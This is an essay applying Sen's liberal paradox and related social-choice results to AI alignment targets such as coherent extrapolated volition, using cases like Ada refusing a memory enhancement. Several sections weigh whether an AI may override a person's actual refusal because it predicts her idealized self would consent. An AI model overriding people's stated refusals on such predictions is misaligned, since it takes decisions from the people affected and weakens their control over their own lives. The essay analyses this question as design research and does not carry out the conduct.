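Suppose Ben has gone without the enhancement, so that only Ada's decision remains. In state *a* she has it, and in state *c* neither of them does. Ada refuses because she believes it would make every painful memory as vivid as on the day it happened. She is wrong, but she doesn't believe the AI when it tells her so. If she knew the truth, she would want the enhancement. Everyone else's idealized self wishes her well and wants her to have it too.

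Ada's opt-out gives *c* > *a*, and weak Pareto, applied to idealized preferences, gives *a* > *c*. No ranking can do both.

A combining rule of this kind takes two profiles, one of actual rankings and one of idealized rankings. Suppose the rule must work for every such pair of profiles, that one person's actual preference is decisive over two states, *p* and *q*, and that weak Pareto applies to the idealized rankings. If this person actually prefers *p* to *q* while everyone's idealized ranking puts *q* above *p*, the rule must rank *p* above *q* by decisiveness and *q* above *p* by weak Pareto, so no rule can meet all three conditions.

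If only one person is protected, a rule can satisfy Sen's conditions by copying that person's ranking. Copying the actual Ada's ranking doesn't work here, because she doesn't share the unanimous preference of the idealized people. The conflict arises even if the others care only about Ada's good and want for her only what her idealized self would want. It would still arise if she were the only person in the world.

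This conflict has the same form as the one that arises when two people are decisive over the same pair of states. Designers can prevent that one by giving people separate spheres, but this doesn't help here because idealized unanimity applies to every pair of states, including those that differ only in Ada's memory. They could avoid the conflict if idealization never reversed anyone's preferences about their own private matters, but much of the purpose of idealization is to correct such preferences.

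### How the five responses fare

Trading rights cannot help, because nobody else has a right that Ada could want in exchange. Gibbard's waiver rule also fails. Ada does not waive her claim to *c* over *a*, because with only two states, using it could not lead to any other state. Her claim then rules out *a*, while idealized unanimity rules out *c*. Gibbard's proof that some state always survives assumes that Ada shares every unanimous preference, but she does not share this idealized one.

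Ada's idealized self wants the enhancement, so she would waive the refusal. She would do the same whenever she disagreed with the actual Ada, and whose refusal counts matters only when the two disagree. An actual opt-out that an idealized self can waive therefore gives the same results as an idealized opt-out. The waiver avoids the one-person contradiction only by moving the design to the first row of the table, where Sen's theorem applies.

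The actual Ada could give a waiver in advance. On Monday she might tell the AI to go ahead even if she loses her nerve on Friday. If she then refuses on Friday, the AI has two conflicting instructions, both from the actual Ada. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) discusses reversals of this kind. Some people trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while others trust the later one because people appreciate what is at stake only in the moment. Asking the person which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another choice made at a particular time.

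A right to act is easier to preserve, since only the actual Ada, not her idealized self, can answer a question or turn away from a needle. On the game-form view, the AI respects Ada's right by leaving her memory alone, even though idealized people would all have preferred *a*. Ada and Ben could reach a state they both preferred by giving conditional answers, but here Ada has nobody to coordinate with.

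The hope that idealization removes conflict helps least here, because it concerned disagreements among idealized people, and in this case they all agree. If they agreed on more matters, there would only be more on which their agreement could contradict someone's actual refusal. The contradiction would become rarer if actual people grew more like their idealized selves. Yudkowsky expected this to happen eventually, and thought that people's direct votes could then replace the AI's extrapolation. But he also guessed that an AI following CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. An AI that kept quiet for this reason could do little to change Ada's mind.

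If protected choices limit what unanimity can justify, the AI must respect Ada's refusal. This view is easier to defend here than in the original case, where respecting both choices left Ada and Ben with an outcome they both ranked below another, because Ada now gets what she says she wants. Unanimity normally helps justify a choice because nobody objects to it. When idealized people all agree, though, an actual person may still object, and here that person is Ada, whose memory the AI would change.

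On the remaining view, the aggregate of idealized preferences determines which choices the AI protects. The result depends on what idealized people would want the AI to do about refusals they consider mistaken, and this may differ from one refusal to another.

### A prediction or a decision

Supporters of an idealized opt-out can say that an AI that obeys Ada's mistaken refusal is like someone who hands Fred the empty box. In a milder example from Arbital, a friend asks for orange juice, you find only lemonade in the refrigerator, and you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what you know. It would be strange for an AI to correct people's mistakes about everything except their own bodies and minds, where mistakes can harm them most.

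In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch describes a case that supports overriding even an actual refusal. You are about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. Enoch can't warn you in time because you share no language, so he holds you back. Perhaps he may do this, since you would have agreed if you had known the bridge was unstable.

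The important difference in Ada's case is that she has already heard the explanation and still says no. In the other two cases, your friend can leave the lemonade on the table, and Enoch can let go of you once the interpreter has explained.

Pettit distinguishes direct control, where people settle a matter by choosing, from indirect control, where what they would have chosen settles it even though they don't get to choose. An idealized opt-out gives Ada neither. Indirect control depends on what the actual Ada would choose if somebody asked her, and in this case somebody has. An idealized opt-out depends instead on the AI's prediction of what she would choose if she were different. She cannot exercise it, because her saying no doesn't settle the matter if the AI reports that she would have said yes.

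Enoch's distinction between two concerns about autonomy explains why that matters. Suppose his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy because the decision is his to make, even though none of his deep commitments is at stake. Enoch calls this concern sovereignty. She cannot defend her refusal by saying that he would have decided otherwise under different conditions. He concludes that hypothetical consent in such cases "really is no consent at all."

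Ada's false belief does not clearly weaken her claim to decide. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises people's autonomy over their decisions. If so, Ada's refusal is fully autonomous even though it rests on a mistake about painful memories.

Enoch's other concern, nonalienation, is that people should be able to live by the commitments they identify with. Hypothetical consent can help here. Doctors may give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who would have objected only from a fear of needles, since the patient might well want to be rid of that fear. It is more troubling to give one to an unconscious Christian Scientist, whose refusal would express her faith. Enoch stipulates that both patients would drop their objections if they were fully rational, so the difference depends on how deeply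 each objection reflects the patient's commitments, and idealizing their reasoning cannot explain it.

Under an idealized opt-out, the AI would record the believer as consenting to the transfusion if better reasoning would lead her to give up her faith. She would lose the decision, and the AI would violate a commitment central to who she is. CEV is supposed to include only the desires that people want it to include. That might protect her faith, but only if the AI asks the believer as she is now which desires to include.

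Having an opt-out follow actual preferences also has a serious drawback, because it protects people's mistakes. Yudkowsky advises humans not to override a friend who disagrees, but he judges a more powerful helper differently. He imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous and then grants it when Fred insists. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred with such a genie and killing him with a bullet.

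Honouring an opt-out is safer than granting a wish, since refusing the enhancement only leaves Ada's memory as it is. But if Ada refused the cure for a fatal disease because of a false belief about its side effects, an AI that honoured her refusal would let her die even though it knew her belief was false.

### Which choices count as mistakes

Economists face a related problem when they use a person's conflicting choices to judge how well off that person is. Bernheim and Rangel propose counting option A as better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. They extend this to groups by treating a state as efficient unless there is another state that everybody unambiguously chooses over it.

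Suppose the AI applies this test to Ada, counting both her actual refusal and the choice it predicts her idealized self would make. She actually chooses *c*, but her idealized self would choose *a*, so neither is unambiguously better for her. The unanimity in favour of *a* disappears, so both states are efficient and the AI can honour her refusal. This removes the one-person contradiction, but Sen's can still arise because actual and idealized choices might coincide in a profile like Ada and Ben's original one.

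The solution also goes too far for CEV. If every actual choice counts, one person's mistaken objection to a public vaccination programme would break unanimity just as Ada's refusal does. The designers could count actual choices only within the chooser's own protected sphere, but they would then be accepting that protected choices limit unanimity.

Bernheim and Rangel would also let an analyst exclude a choice if the person was wrong about the options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. For example, American visitors to Britain are often injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Their stepping out is not good evidence that they want to be in front of a car. If Ada's refusal is such a choice, the AI can exclude it. Then *a* is unambiguously better for her, and the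 contradiction returns.

Ada's refusal may well qualify, since she is wrong about what the enhancement does. But the test would exclude far fewer refusals than idealization would. It doesn't justify ignoring a refusal merely because decades of reflection would change her values. Bernheim and Rangel also want evidence that something went wrong, such as a simple test showing that a person ignored critical information. They call a choice a mistake only if it conflicts with what the person chooses under conditions that raise no such suspicion.

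Even if all these conditions are met, that shows only that Ada would be better off with the enhancement. Enoch still gets to decide about the salt, even though he may be equally wrong about it.

### Whether idealized people would honour a mistaken refusal

A supporter of CEV may reply that the contradiction will not arise, because people's idealized selves would want the AI to honour their actual refusals. CEV allows for such wishes, since people's extrapolated volitions can have the AI rewrite itself or shut down.

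Testing this reply requires a fuller description of the states. In *a* the AI now gives Ada the enhancement although she has refused it, and in *c* her refusal stands. If her idealized self would count being overridden as a loss of 10 and the enhancement as a gain of only 3, it would prefer *c*. Idealized people would then no longer agree on *a*, so nothing would contradict her refusal.

Now suppose that the actual Ada refuses the cure for a fatal disease, but her idealized self values the cure at 100 and would rather be overridden. Unless somebody else's idealized self objects, unanimity returns and brings back the contradiction. The reply therefore works for minor mistakes but tends to fail for grave ones.

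Idealized people might instead want a general rule that the AI must honour every refusal, however harmful. Actual people have good reason to want this rule, because they rarely know in advance who will be right. That reason is weaker for an idealized Ada, who has the AI's information and so knows that this particular refusal is a mistake. She might still want the rule because she thinks nobody should have the power to override her, or because she doubts that the AI's predictions about people are as accurate as it estimates. If she still wants the rule even when her refusal will kill her, she prefers *c* after all, and the contradiction disappears again.

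But the AI would still have to predict whether she holds to it. If designers honour actual refusals only because idealized people approve, the opt-out indirectly follows idealized preferences, and it stops applying whenever the AI predicts that Ada's idealized self would want to be overridden. If they honour actual refusals whatever the AI predicts, they accept that some refusals will be upheld even though they go against everyone's considered wishes, including those of the person who refuses.

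## How often the conflict would arise among billions of people

Sen proved his theorem with a single preference profile, and he noted in 1970 that only particular patterns of preference cause the conflict. If those patterns almost never occur, an AI's designers might promise both opt-outs and respect for unanimity, and accept a tiny risk of breaking one promise.

### Counting profiles

Three of the possible states in Ada and Ben's case are that only Ada has the enhancement (*a*), only Ben has it (*b*), or neither does (*c*). Ada is decisive over *a* and *c*, and Ben over *b* and *c*. Without ties, each can rank these three states in six ways, which gives 36 pairs of rankings. The cycle *c* > *a* > *b* > *c* occurs only if Ada ranks them *c*, *a*, *b* and Ben ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*. The reverse cycle also requires one particular pair of rankings, so 2 of the 36 pairs (5.6 percent) cause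 a conflict.

If we add people who have no protected choice in the matter, a cycle requires all of them to share Ada and Ben's preference between *a* and *b*. Each extra person with an independent random ranking therefore halves the chance of a cycle, which is 0.02 percent with ten people and about one in five billion with thirty.

Julian Blau made a similar count in 1975, which Dougherty and Edward cite in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*. With two people, four states and one protected pair per person, only 4 of the 5,625 possible preference profiles cause a conflict. Blau expected the share to fall as the number of people grew.

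### When everyone has a protected choice

In a real society everyone has private matters, not just two people. Dougherty and Edward simulated three people who each decide one yes-or-no matter, such as whether to sleep on the back or the belly. This gives eight states, and they made every ranking of the states equally likely. A cycle appeared in 66.6 percent of trials. In another simulation, with 50 options and one randomly assigned pair per person, the share of trials with a conflict rose from 1.5 percent with three people to 70.3 percent with 60. Dougherty and Edward concluded that the paradox may be common, especially in large groups.

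Most of these cycles have little to do with unanimity, so they don't contradict the halving. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs. On average, groups of three people agreed on about 432 of them, and groups of 41 agreed on fewer than 4. In the larger groups, people's protected choices mostly conflicted with each other, as Ruth's and Tom's did over their bedroom walls.

For the three sleepers, the frequency of such cycles can be calculated exactly. The eight states correspond to the corners of a cube. Each of the 12 edges joins two states that differ only in how one person sleeps, and that person's preference gives the edge a direction. If rankings are random, all 4,096 patterns of directions are equally likely, and 2,234 of them contain a cycle. Protected choices alone cause a cycle 54.5 percent of the time, and unanimity adds only about 12 percentage points.

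Random rankings cause so many of these cycles because they usually make what people want for themselves depend on what others do. Only one random ranking in eight gives a sleeper the same preferred position whatever the other two do. In contrast, most people who like sleeping on their backs like it however their neighbours sleep.

Suppose everyone's preference about their own matter is unconditional and their rankings are otherwise random. If everyone decides their own matter, they reach one particular state, and each other state violates at least one person's protected choice. The AI has no acceptable option only if everyone prefers some other state to the one they reach. For two people, this happens in 4 of the 144 possible pairs of rankings, including both versions of the enhancement case.

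For *N* people, the chance of a conflict is at most (2/3)^*N* − (1/2)^*N* − (*N*/6)(1/2)^(*N*−1). This bound comes from comparing the state they reach with every other state. A person whose own matter is the same in both states prefers the other one with a chance of 1/2. A person who would lose their own choice prefers it with a chance of 1/6, because they would have to care more about the other changes than about that choice. Multiplying these chances across all *N* people, then adding up the results for every combination of people who could lose their choice, gives the first term. The other two terms remove the state they reach and the states in which only one person loses their choice, since that person would always object.

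| People, each with one private matter | Chance of a conflict |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 percent |
| 5 | at most 4.8 percent |
| 10 | at most 1.3 percent |
| 20 | at most 0.03 percent |
| 100 | at most 0.0000000000000003 percent |

Adding people adds states on which everyone might agree, but beyond a handful of people, the chance of unanimous agreement falls faster than the number of states grows. If people's rankings were independent, Sen's conflict between protected choices and unanimity would almost never arise in a large population.

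### What convergence would do

People's rankings are not independent, because people learn from each other and have similar needs. Idealization is supposed to make their rankings even more similar, which would make unanimity more likely but may also remove the conflict between Ada and Ben.

Return to the ten people and three states, and suppose that reflection draws everyone towards Ben's ranking, *a*, *b*, *c*. Each person independently reaches it with probability *t*, and otherwise has a random ranking. The chance of the original cycle is then

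(1 − *t*)/6 × (1 + 5*t*)/6 × ((1 + *t*)/2)^8.

The first factor is the chance that Ada ranks the states *c*, *a*, *b*, the second is the chance that Ben ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, and the third is the chance that the other eight all prefer *a* to *b*. The conflict is most likely when nearly everyone has converged and Ada has not, so its chance rises from 0.5 percent when *t* is 0.5 to 1.2 percent when *t* is 0.8, more than fifty times the figure for random rankings, and falls to zero when *t* is 1.

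If reflection instead made people indifferent to each other's memories, they would no longer all prefer *a* to *b*, and the conflict would disappear. So how often it arises depends on both how much people converge and what they converge on, which the experiments on meddling do not establish.

### Whether billions of people agree on anything

Even very strong convergence may not produce unanimity among eight billion people. If each person had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of dissenting, the chance that nobody dissented would be 0.03 percent.

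In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg makes the even stronger claim that every course of action leaves somebody worse off. He does not prove it, but it is plausible. Two people with exactly opposite rankings are enough to prevent unanimity on any choice, and the rankings of a fanatic and the heretic he wants to punish may be close to opposite. An AI could compensate many objectors with something else they value, but not a man whose only complaint is that other people are happy. The claim is less certain for idealized people, since reflection might change that man's mind.

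Even if Cederborg is right, Sen's conflict could still arise. Suppose that neither Ada nor Ben has the enhancement today. Ada likes that state best, so no change would benefit both of them. But they both prefer *a* to *b*, which completes their cycle. People can agree that one change would be worse than another even when no change would benefit them all, so Cederborg's claim leaves very few cases where weak Pareto applies but doesn't rule them all out.

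An AI would also find it hard to recognize unanimity. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues examined data in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). When the same question came up again, people changed their answer 6.9 percent of the time. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but if it misread one person in a million, it would still wrongly count 8,000 people as objecting to something that everybody wanted.

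Surveying a sample of people can't show that everyone agrees. If 2,387 randomly chosen people all agreed, about 0.13 percent of the world's population, or ten million people, could still plausibly disagree. Real samples are rarely random, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting biases do not shrink as a sample grows.

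An AI that acted only on unanimous preferences would therefore hardly ever act. To be of much use, it would have to act when nearly everyone agrees, as CEV would.

### Near-unanimity and the lone objector

Suppose the AI ranks one state above another whenever at least 95 percent of people strictly prefer it. In any group of 20 or more, this rule can override a lone objector. If Ada wants to do without the enhancement and everyone else wants her to have it, the rule puts *a* above *c*, while her protected choice puts *c* above *a*. This contradiction requires only one protected choice, as in the case of Dave's knuckles, whereas Sen's theorem requires two.

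A higher threshold only reduces the number of people the AI can override. Among eight billion people, it can override up to 400 million at a threshold of 95 percent and up to 8 million at 99.9 percent.

A large population makes this conflict more likely. Suppose each person has an independent 97 percent chance of thinking that everybody, including themselves, should have the enhancement. Among eight billion people, agreement will almost certainly pass the 95 percent threshold without being unanimous. About 240 million people will not share the view, and any of them who would refuse the enhancement are in Ada's position.

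Indifference gives some protection. If more than 5 percent of people don't care whether Ada has a perfect memory, fewer than 95 percent can want her to have one. Few strangers care how Tom sleeps, so most private matters would probably be safe. But this protection disappears if the AI counts only people who have a view, and CEV's coherence test is closer to that kind of rule.

A threshold also allows cycles without any protected choices, which unanimous preferences alone can never produce. When the three friends chose a holiday, each destination lost to another by two votes to one. The same pattern arises when 20 equal groups of people rank 20 options in the same circular order, with each group starting at a different option. Each option then beats the next by 95 percent to 5, and the last beats the first.

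### Raters, users and private matters

Mishra applied Sen's theorem to people who rate a chatbot's outputs, but rating an output is not usually a private matter. A rater who marks one answer about a political party as better helps change what everyone who asks will read. If two raters disagree, one of them will be disappointed, as in any vote, and Sen's theorem isn't needed to explain why.

Mishra also mentions a student who would rather not see language they consider racist. This example is closer to Sen's case, because what a chatbot writes to a student in private is much like the student's choice of reading. But a setting that each student controls would protect that choice. Sen's conflict would then arise only if students also cared about each other's settings, as Prude and Lewd care about each other's reading. Mishra's remedy of building separate models for particular groups or tasks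 would not prevent the conflict, since a student in one group could still mind what a student in another reads.

The usual training method gives no user a protected choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the questions in training resemble those in use, the average effect on people is the same as if the model answered each question by copying a randomly chosen rater. So a user who was also a rater has no more influence over their own conversations than over anyone else's, and users who were not raters have no influence.

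### What limits on harm cost

Designers can also protect people by limiting how much the AI may harm each of them overall. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a model that chooses at random, so a person with a negative score would be better off with the random model. They then look for the behaviour that gives the highest average welfare without letting anyone's score fall below a chosen minimum.

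A small example shows how limiting each person's loss can greatly reduce the total gain. Ten people share a chatbot that can answer bluntly or gently. Compared with choosing by coin toss, nine of them gain 1 each if it is always blunt, and the tenth loses 4, so the total gain is 5. If nobody may lose more than 1, the chatbot can be blunt only 62.5 percent of the time. The nine then gain 0.25 each, the tenth loses 1, and the total falls to 1.25. If nobody may lose anything, the chatbot has to choose by coin toss, and the total gain is zero.

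Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such floors on the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without floors, some people ended up worse off than under random choice, whether the AI maximized average welfare or used the ordinary training method. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the limit became stricter. A small number of people accounted for almost all of this decline, and removing any one of them would have benefited everyone else. In theory, each further tightening lowers average welfare by at least as much as the one before.

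They also measured how much welfare is lost when a randomly chosen person settles each question, a method that gives everyone equal influence and no reason to lie about their preferences. Average welfare fell short of the highest possible level by 15.7 percent for kidney allocation, 26.0 percent for chatbot responses, 31.0 percent for food donations and 41.8 percent for trolley problems, which are choices about whom to save in an accident. The loss was greater where majorities were narrower. For chatbot responses, this method still left some people worse off than a coin toss would.

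These results depend on rough estimates of what people want. The model of preferences correctly predicted 74.5 percent of the chatbot comparisons held back to test it. The researchers also split each person's answers in half and used each half to estimate how much that person affected the others. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39, so the data support the general pattern better than any judgment about whose protection would burden others.

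Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a compromise in which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. For a chosen number γ between 0 and 1, (1 − γ) times the person's loss must not exceed γ times the average gain. When γ is 0, nobody may lose anything compared with an agreed starting point. When γ is 0.8, a person may have to accept a loss of up to four times the average gain.

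Neither rule lets Ada opt out. An AI that obeyed a floor could give her the enhancement against her will and make up for it with something else she values. Protecting the choice itself may well burden other people less than these floors did, because an AI can leave Ada's memory alone without changing anyone else's. In the study, people shared one model, so protecting one person changed the answers that everyone received.
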